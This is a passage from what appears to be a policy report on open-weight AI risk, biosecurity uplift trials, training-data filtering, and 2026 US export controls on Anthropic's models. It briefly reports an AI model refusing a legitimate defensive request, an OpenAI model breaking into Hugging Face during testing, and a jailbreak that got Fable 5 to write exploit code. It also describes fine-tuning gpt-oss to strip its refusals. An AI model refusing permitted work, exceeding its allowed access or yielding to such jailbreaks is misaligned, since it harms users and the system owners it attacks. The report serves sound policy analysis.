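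The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made that comparison in January 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had small teams spend seven weeks planning an imaginary biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. This result agreed with the view the NTIA took later that year, but the study had too few teams to detect anything except a large effect. It also tested models from 2023 and assessed only written plans.

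### Novices at a screen and in a laboratory

By early 2025 models were doing much better on biology tests. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models also outperformed PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and working out why experiments had failed. Neither result shows that a beginner could put the answers to use.

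Two trials published in February 2026 tested beginners and got very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no biology experience eight sets of difficult problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for some problems. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and the true figure probably lies between 2.6 and 6.9. The researchers had scores from experts working without AI on four of the sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three. The models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, which suggests that people were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90 per cent of participants said the models' safeguards gave them little trouble.

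But the trial was small. Ten people without scientific backgrounds did the written problems, switching between working with and without models, and another 47 did the programming tasks. A few participants also found some of the questions online. More importantly, answering questions correctly on a screen doesn't show that someone could make an experiment work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Earlier laboratory trials had ten participants or fewer. The volunteers worked four hours a day, five days a week, on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus they used was harmless. Their only training was in safety rules and, before the researchers split them into groups, in how to use a language model.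 One group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three main tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Too few people succeeded for the trial to show much about whether models helped. The results are statistically consistent with anything from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to models raising it 2.6 times. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they got, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

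Other results from the same trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. At growing cells, 69 per cent of people with models succeeded, against 55 per cent of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. The models were worst at advising on DNA assembly, where they often recommended the wrong sequences or ingredients. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

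In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. Hong and colleagues report a forecast that 12 per cent of participants would succeed without models and 27 per cent with them. Both figures were too high, which suggests that people who worry about AI and biology underestimate how hard laboratory work is for beginners.

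The laboratory trial is the better guide to what a novice could have done in mid-2025, and it gives little reason to treat the models of that time like nerve agents. But it does not show that current models are harmless. Open-weight models have probably overtaken the hosted ones that Hong and colleagues tested, and people have had more practice using AI models. The trial also left out the groups that may gain most, such as trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer that a beginner would spend a week pursuing. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers should state which kind of attacker a test represents, and notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately funded state weapons programme.

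Companies have acted on weaker evidence than this. In 2025, Anthropic's trials of Claude Opus 4 found that it helped novices plan how to acquire biological weapons. Such trials typically had only eight to ten participants, but the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on the model. A company can easily add safeguards to a hosted model and remove them later if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

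### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI tested how dangerous other people could make gpt-oss-120b if it published the model's weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had skilled engineers, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't train such a model from scratch. They trained away the model's refusals, which barely reduced its abilities, and then trained it to be as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

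Under OpenAI's internal rules, a model's biological ability is "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its hosted model o3 to be below that level, so it compared the modified gpt-oss with o3. The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests and about as well on a set from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. It did no better than o3 at hacking, and neither model could get through a simulated computer network without hints. Extra training in hacking made little difference, because the model mostly failed through general problems such as managing its time badly and giving up too early.

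OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that before the release, the company asked whether an attacker could bring the model up to the High level and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On the first question, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the company's own training methods had not brought the model to that level. On the second, OpenAI thought the release would not be a significant advance, because on most tests some other open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well. The second question is the marginal-risk test that the NTIA had recommended, and the answer helped persuade OpenAI to publish.

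Testing a deliberately worsened version was better than checking whether the released version refuses bad requests. Wallace and colleagues were also cautious in their comparison with rivals. They did not give DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models the same harmful training, so they probably overstated what gpt-oss added. But they had limited training data and used simple tools, so a determined attacker might have got more out of the model. OpenAI was also judging its own product. A few weeks earlier it had released ChatGPT Agent, a hosted system that it treated as High in biology, so the model it gave away was not far behind one that it thought needed extra protection.

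The other weakness, which Bengio and colleagues found in the marginal-risk test itself, is that small increases add up. If companies accepted any release that raised a novice's 1 per cent chance of completing some dangerous task by less than half a percentage point, ten releases that each added 0.2 points would all pass, and together they would triple the chance to 3 per cent. Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider the absolute risk as well.

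Something similar may already be happening. In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI published its first open-weight model, Beam. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates its effect on biological, chemical and hacking risks as "Limited", meaning that it does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. Reflection AI ran 13 open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, through a test of practical knowledge about pathogens that experts consider possible weapons. Beam had the highest score, 61 per cent, and the lowest was 48 per cent. The reference score for human experts was 31 per cent. Beam's rating is correct by the company's definition, because four other models were within a point of it. But the definition would let a developer publish almost anything that its competitors had nearly matched. (The test consists of written questions, and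 Reflection AI warns that such scores do not show whether a model would help anybody in a laboratory.)

### How far open models lag behind hosted ones

Governments that prefer to strengthen defences rather than restrict weights need to know how long they have before open-weight models match today's frontier models. Bengio and colleagues put this lag at less than a year in February 2026, and AISI has estimated four to eight months for general ability. For hacking, the most careful estimate is in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026.

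AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a technically minded beginner could do to some that normally require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The simulated network had no defenders, so the results do not show that these models could break into a well-run company. The open models' safeguards hardly hindered the tests.

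The open models were also cheaper to run. An attempt on the simulated network cost about 85 dollars with either Claude model, 46 with GLM-5.2 and just over one dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far. Attackers who can afford many attempts may care about price as much as about the lag.

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026 two hosted models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the biggest gains in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. If the lag had stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight model would have matched them between August and November. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out after AISI's July estimate, did not match them. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested it on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. The Decoder, a technology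 news site, reported that Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model yet but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

The shorter lag Raschka reports for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, is based on a general index, which is a poor measure of hacking ability. The Kimi K3 result suggests the lag in hacking may have grown again. A government could reasonably plan for a lag of half a year but should not count on that much time after every advance.

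### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If dangerous knowledge makes a model's weights dangerous, a developer could leave that knowledge out by filtering the training data. This resembles older attempts to keep research findings secret, except that the information stays in libraries and is withheld only from the model. Safety training usually leaves the knowledge in the weights, which is why fine-tuning can undo the safety training so easily.

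*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the filtering of training data by training several models from scratch that differed only in their training text. A program searched hundreds of millions of documents for terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter discarded every document with at least two of these terms, about one in twelve. For part of the training data, a milder version passed the flagged documents to a second program, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

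The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of knowledge related to biological threats, but did as well as the unfiltered model in unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on about 300 million word fragments of specialised text to supply the missing knowledge. The filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered one throughout. Earlier methods of protecting open-weight models had failed after a few hundred rounds of such training or fewer, while filtering withstood 10,000. Further training on unrelated text, which can accidentally undo other safeguards, did not restore the knowledge either.

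An attacker could train for longer, which would cost little. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get, because the fairly harmless collection they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to put together. That might stop a lone attacker, but not a state.

These models were also small, with 6.9 billion weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than 400 times as large. OpenAI got a less encouraging result with a larger model, gpt-oss. It screened some hazardous text out of the training data and roughly halved several collections of biology data. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as the hosted model o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. The two results are compatible, because a model can learn a fact from half as many documents but not from none. They suggest that filtering has to be thorough to work.

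The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of this frontier model. The filtering lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. This doubled its failure rate but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over its predecessor, which had scored 33 per cent.

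The difference probably arises because knowledge of pathogens consists largely of particular facts, many of them in specialised papers, while hacking is mostly programming. A model with general programming skill can often identify how software might fail, even if it was not trained on material about attacks. Similarly, Wallace and colleagues found that training gpt-oss on hacking did little because the model lacked more general skills. As developers improve those skills for ordinary customers, hacking ability will probably improve too, even if they leave material about hacking out of the training data.

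### Modular training

Filtering takes knowledge away from everybody, including people who need it for their work. Training two versions of a frontier model, one with the dangerous material and one without, would avoid this but would be extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method, which adds a removable compartment of extra weights for each kind of sensitive knowledge. When the text is about virology, for example, training updates only the virology compartment. Deleting that compartment should leave a model much like one never trained on that text.

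A company could keep the complete model on its own computers for approved laboratories and publish the weights without the sensitive compartments. In experiments on models with up to 5 billion weights, a single modular model behaved much like several separately filtered ones. The company AE Studio led the research, working with Anthropic. AE Studio's chief executive said in a press release that simulated attackers could not train the missing knowledge back in. He has an interest in saying so, though the claim fits what O'Brien and colleagues found. Anthropic, more cautiously, calls the results preliminary. It has not used the method in any of its products and is not sure that it ever will.

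Modular training would probably have the same difficulty with hacking as filtering does. If the ability to hack comes from ordinary programming knowledge, it will be in the part of the model that everyone receives.

### What filtering cannot keep out

A filtered model can still use knowledge that someone gives it later. In an "open-book" test, O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, and the models did well. Another safeguard, which scrambles how a model processes text on a dangerous subject, made them worse at using the passage, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and access to the passage.

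O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the passage could read it without a model, so the model adds little. The trial by Zhang and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. Their internet-only group could search for anything but was only about a quarter as accurate as the group with models. Finding a paper is apparently much easier than understanding it, and a filtered model with a search tool might still help people understand it. But the models in that trial were unfiltered, so nobody knows how much of their advantage a filtered model would keep.

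Removing dangerous knowledge from models also makes them less useful to scientists and defenders. The filter discarded one document in twelve, and much of that text was probably useful to people who study vaccines or infections. O'Brien and colleagues think that better filters could reduce this loss. They also suggest that companies could give trusted users of hosted models access to a database of the missing material. A similar database for people who download the weights would work only if its owner checked who was using it, so they would lose some of the independence that makes open weights attractive. The loss is harder to avoid in cybersecurity. When Moonshot lowered Kimi's hacking score, it may also have made the model worse at finding flaws for system owners to repair.

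Attackers can also switch to an unfiltered open-weight model. If a competitor publishes one of similar ability to the filtered model, anyone who wants the missing knowledge will download it instead. Filtering would reduce the total danger only if most leading developers did it, and even then a single capable unfiltered release would undo much of the benefit for as long as people could find copies.

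### Safer release, or a reason to release

Whether Moonshot's filtering made the public safer depends on what the company would otherwise have done. The published Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the same model unfiltered and 33 per cent for the previous Kimi model, so releasing it was less dangerous than releasing the unfiltered version but more dangerous than releasing nothing. Moonshot had published the weights of earlier models without such filtering and would probably have published this one too, so the filtering was most likely a modest gain. The same technique could increase the danger if it led a company to publish weights it would otherwise have kept private.

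Some supporters of open models would build policy around methods of this kind. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the American government to promise tens of billions of dollars to companies whose open-weight models meet safety and performance standards. He would also share methods for removing dangerous abilities with China, much as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called modular training promising in a July 2026 statement on the company's website, but wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or hosted. He fears that a biological attack might take little time to prepare while a defence takes years.

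Hedlin's proposal is more convincing for biology than for hacking, where the only result from a frontier model is Moonshot's. In both fields, a standard would have to specify what testers measure. A developer can truthfully report that filtering lowered a score, or that a rival's model is just as capable, and still release a model that helps attackers a great deal. A stricter test would combine the methods of Wallace and O'Brien. Testers would give the filtered model a search tool, have skilled people try to train the missing abilities back in, and compare the result with a fixed limit instead of with models other companies have already released. No government had set such a limit when Moonshot published its weights in November 2026.

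## April–August 2026: the United States restricts a hosted model

In June 2026 the US government restricted a hosted frontier model over concerns about hacking. It had not published any limit on the capabilities a model may have.

Anthropic had announced Mythos in April as a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It gave access only to a small group of companies and agencies, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems first. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the question of who should have access has been contentious ever since.

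On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Much of it concerned cyber defence. Agencies had to prioritise protecting their own networks, help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools, and set up a clearinghouse to find and patch software flaws. The order also set out a voluntary scheme for examining AI models. Officials would devise a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they gave it to other partners. Chatham House reports that the period was originally to be 90 days, until companies lobbied against it.

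The order also had a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) credits the disclaimer to David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, who thought licensing would let the biggest laboratories shape the rules in their own favour. The disclaimer meant only that the order created no new power to license models. Another clause left agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

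### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. It gave Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners and released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking, to the public. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way past Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and the government learned of it.

Accounts of what happened next differ. Officials told Fox Business that Anthropic had brushed off their concerns, even though they had warned the company that this release would be the first test of the executive order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything. The source said officials gave no details in their first call and asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

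On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes its main demand, that Anthropic get a licence before providing either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", even one in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic noted that the restriction covered its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it switched both models off for everyone.

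Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). An annex to his letter named the institutions. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

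He lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw the letter for Reuters, report that Lutnick could bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

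### How export law reached a hosted model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of civilian technology that could also have military uses. The department usually does this publicly by adding an entry to a list, as it did with model weights in January 2025. It can also send a single company a private notice, called an is-informed letter, that it needs a licence. Brian Egan, a former government lawyer, writes in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before it published a broader rule. He knew of no earlier order as broad as the one Anthropic received.

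Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported hacking ability gave the government a factual basis for concern about that risk, but it found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to impose a licence requirement covering all foreigners.

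The letter applied inside the United States because of a doctrine called deemed exports. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country, since the engineer could take the knowledge home. The doctrine made sense for blueprints and manufacturing methods, but it covered much more when applied to a model that companies had built into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned clients that a foreign employee could cause a breach by using an internal tool that automatically passed requests to Fable 5. The rule would also have shut many of the people who build frontier models out of their own work. Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) put the foreign-born share of technical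 staff at the leading American laboratories at up to 70 per cent.

The most doubtful step was treating the use of a hosted model as an export. When a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the customer receives an answer, but the weights stay on the provider's computers. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if they received neither the technology behind it nor its source code. Its 2025 rule on weights followed the same reasoning. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote use, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought it lacked that power. The department's best argument is probably that working attack code is dangerous technology in itself, so supplying it to a foreigner through a model is an export. That would justify controlling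 certain answers, but hardly banning every use of the model.

On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had skipped the consultation and public notice that the law requires for controls on emerging technology. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether open-weight models could do the same things. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not have to.

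Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and sued the government on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports the company's claim that the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Lutnick withdrew the directive a week later, which probably gave the company most of what it wanted. The directive's legal basis looks weak, but it did not need a strong one to work, because a company that doubts such an order has to obey it or risk prosecution while it waits for a judge.

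### How serious the flaw was

An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, which might take a few weeks. On that view, even a short delay was useful. Officials also told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. According to Anthropic, this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and the model wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that many weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new filter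 that stopped the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests.

By the marginal-risk test, this jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but other researchers could check it with publicly available models. The company also says that the Commerce Department's own testers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Still, officials might reasonably have expected more serious jailbreaks to follow, since researchers had found a way past the safeguards within three days of release, and Anthropic itself thought someone would eventually find a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. Without seeing that evaluation,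 outsiders can't judge whether the government's wider fear was justified.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons on 30 June, the day the restrictions ended. Fable 5 was available to the public again the next morning, so the administration either did not take the comparison literally or was very confident in the model's filters.

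### The suspicion of retaliation

Many people doubted that security was the only motive, because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic that had grown out of negotiations over a military contract. In late February and early March, President Trump and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and forbidden defence contractors to do business with it. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the record that officials produced to justify those actions "slim".

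The evidence that the June action was retaliation is circumstantial, and some evidence suggests it wasn't. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos against foreign targets, so at least part of the government valued the company. Officials also held back an OpenAI model, although OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House. Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, acknowledges that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties. Bad relations may explain that difference better than they explain why the government acted at all.

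Egan thought the Commerce Department could end the speculation by saying publicly what threat it had in mind, what a company must do about it, and whether other models were likely to face the same treatment. But a public account of a jailbreak would help attackers use it and, as in the *Progressive* case, official action would confirm that the information was worth having. A private letter is also faster than public rule-making, which usually takes months or years. Lutnick's spokesman pointed out that the department had dealt with its concerns about Mythos in two weeks.

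These are good reasons for keeping the technique secret but much weaker ones for keeping the standard secret, because a developer cannot meet a standard it does not know. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the department was increasingly making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives his own party, but not the other, early access to a powerful model before an election.

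### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos. It had planned an open launch but, at the government's request, began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release* reports that the administration approved customers case by case and wanted time for intelligence agencies to spot threats before hostile governments could use the model. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and did not want it to become the normal process, because it kept the best tools from network defenders and others. On 8 July the administration agreed to a broad launch.

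The voluntary framework that the June order had called for was ready by early August. On 4 August, White House staff went through it with a handful of companies but did not let them scan or photograph it. The framework has not been made public, and in mid-October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was still asking which models it covered. What is known about it comes from people who were briefed. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, with neither term clearly defined. One source told Axios that the definition amounted to telling companies they would know a frontier model when they made one. Nolan also reports that the framework appears to leave out open-weight models.

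During the 30-day review, according to Axios, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access. The limit on employees would be demanding because laboratories use their unreleased models for their own research. The framework had no procedure for publicly reporting harm that a model caused before release, although an OpenAI model had already broken into Hugging Face during testing.

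Critics on both left and right think this amounts to licensing. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime", and the Center for American Progress used nearly the same words. Their argument depends on what would happen to a company that declined to take part. Kessler hinted at the answer in July, when he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's path. OpenAI described its own cooperation as voluntary, and legally it was, but the company had seen its main competitor lose its two best products overnight.

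The critics who call this arrangement licensing are mostly right, but someone who applies to run a nuclear plant can read the criteria and challenge a refusal in court. A developer in August 2026 had to seek approval with few of those protections. The government's power was also less secure than it would have been under a licensing law. If a court ruled that using a hosted model is not an export, officials would lose their main threat against a company that refused to cooperate. Anthropic wanted Congress to create a transparent legal process through which the government could block unsafe releases.

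### Compared with uranium and nerve agents

The June directive and the August framework had some of the six parts of material-style control.

| Part | June directive | August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| List | Two models named in a private letter | A vague definition and a classified threshold |
| Licence | Needed to give foreigners access, but not to train, hold or use the models in the United States | None in law; government review before release |
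| Accounting | None | Logs of who uses a model during the review |
| Inspection | None required, though Anthropic cooperated with government testers | Up to 30 days of testing, by consent |
| Border control | Worldwide, and for foreigners inside the country | None known |
| Penalties | Criminal and civil | None of its own, but the department could send another letter |

Border control and penalties were the strongest parts of the June controls. In one way they went further than the rules for chemicals. A British factory can sell phosgene abroad under known conditions, but Lutnick gave Anthropic no criteria for getting a licence. The list of controlled items was the weakest part, because Lutnick's letter named only two products and did not cover a rival's model with the same abilities. Nobody had to account for copies of the weights. In August, secure storage and access logs came closer to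 how a nuclear plant guards its stock, but only for a month and only at companies that agreed to them.

The directive worked within hours because Anthropic could switch the models off without having to find or collect anything from its users. Anthropic later repaired the flaw by adding a filter on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. If it had published Fable's weights on 9 June, it could not have switched off or filtered the copies people had downloaded, and the exclusion for published material would have left the directive with little legal force.

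People could still download Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model that could find the same flaws as Fable 5, throughout the 18 days. On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, and advertised it as free of borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser present this as the market's response to the directive. But Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, so the directive could have influenced the advertising but is unlikely to have influenced the release. Their argument about trust is more convincing. Foreign customers had learned that an American official could cut off a service they depended on without notice or explanation, and the European Union lost access to Mythos only days after Anthropic had offered it. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". The obvious remedy for customers who fear a cutoff is a model whose weights are on their own computers.

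## July–September 2026: the dispute over banning open-weight models

Many American companies already used open-weight models, often Chinese ones, because they were cheap and good enough for ordinary work. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to different models. Airbnb's customer service agent ran on Alibaba's Qwen, and the coding tool Cursor had built one of its models on a version of Kimi.

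On 16 July 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-weight model that scored near the top of general benchmarks and cost much less to use than its American rivals. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, the US government seemed to be moving towards a ban on Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that officials had considered four ways to discourage the use of Chinese models the previous year. One was to add Chinese laboratories to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. The department also drafted rules under its powers over technology supply chains. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach,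 and security agencies considered issuing a public warning. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four plans, but some of the most influential had since left.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that Kratsios alleged Moonshot had used a platform designed to evade detection and had accessed export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP". He added that the government would consider sanctions and Entity List restrictions if Chinese firms' covert distillation amounted to theft.

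Moonshot denied the charge. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes Lambert's view that Fable 5 probably came out too late to have been used to train Kimi K3. The dates support him. Because of the June restrictions, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for less than three weeks when Kimi K3 appeared. Moonshot may still have copied older models. Anthropic had earlier accused it and two other Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

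Officials complained about both theft and danger, which call for different remedies. To address theft, the government could punish Moonshot and leave American open-weight models alone. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the administration was drawing this distinction, defending open models and ordinary distillation while attacking covert distillation. If the problem was danger, the developer's nationality would hardly matter, because an attacker can use an American model just as well. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3's hacking ability gave only weak evidence of danger.

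### The industry letter

On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and 21 other companies and organisations published an open letter defending open weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, signed over the weekend but Anthropic did not. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, whom Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists alongside the text. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that the letter never mentions China directly.

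The signatories argued that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without paying frontier prices, keep the market competitive, and give customers control over their own data. They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control a model after release and modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find and fix more faults in a model they can examine. They wanted targeted legal remedies for unlawful copying and opposed "premature restrictions on open models".

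The best evidence for the claim about defenders came from the same month. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyse the attack. The model refused because its safeguards misclassified the request as hacking, so the company ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. Having this option is an advantage of open weights, though a provider could remove much of that advantage by giving verified defenders a less restricted version of its model, as Anthropic had done with Mythos.

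Many signatories stood to gain financially. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) notes that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and that companies such as Replit, which build products on other developers' models, want cheap ones. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may simply not have wanted officials to decide which models companies could offer. The delivery company DoorDash, which also signed, was already sending some internal tasks to Kimi. These interests don't make the signatories' arguments wrong, but the number of signatures is better evidence of how many businesses use open models than of how safe the models are.

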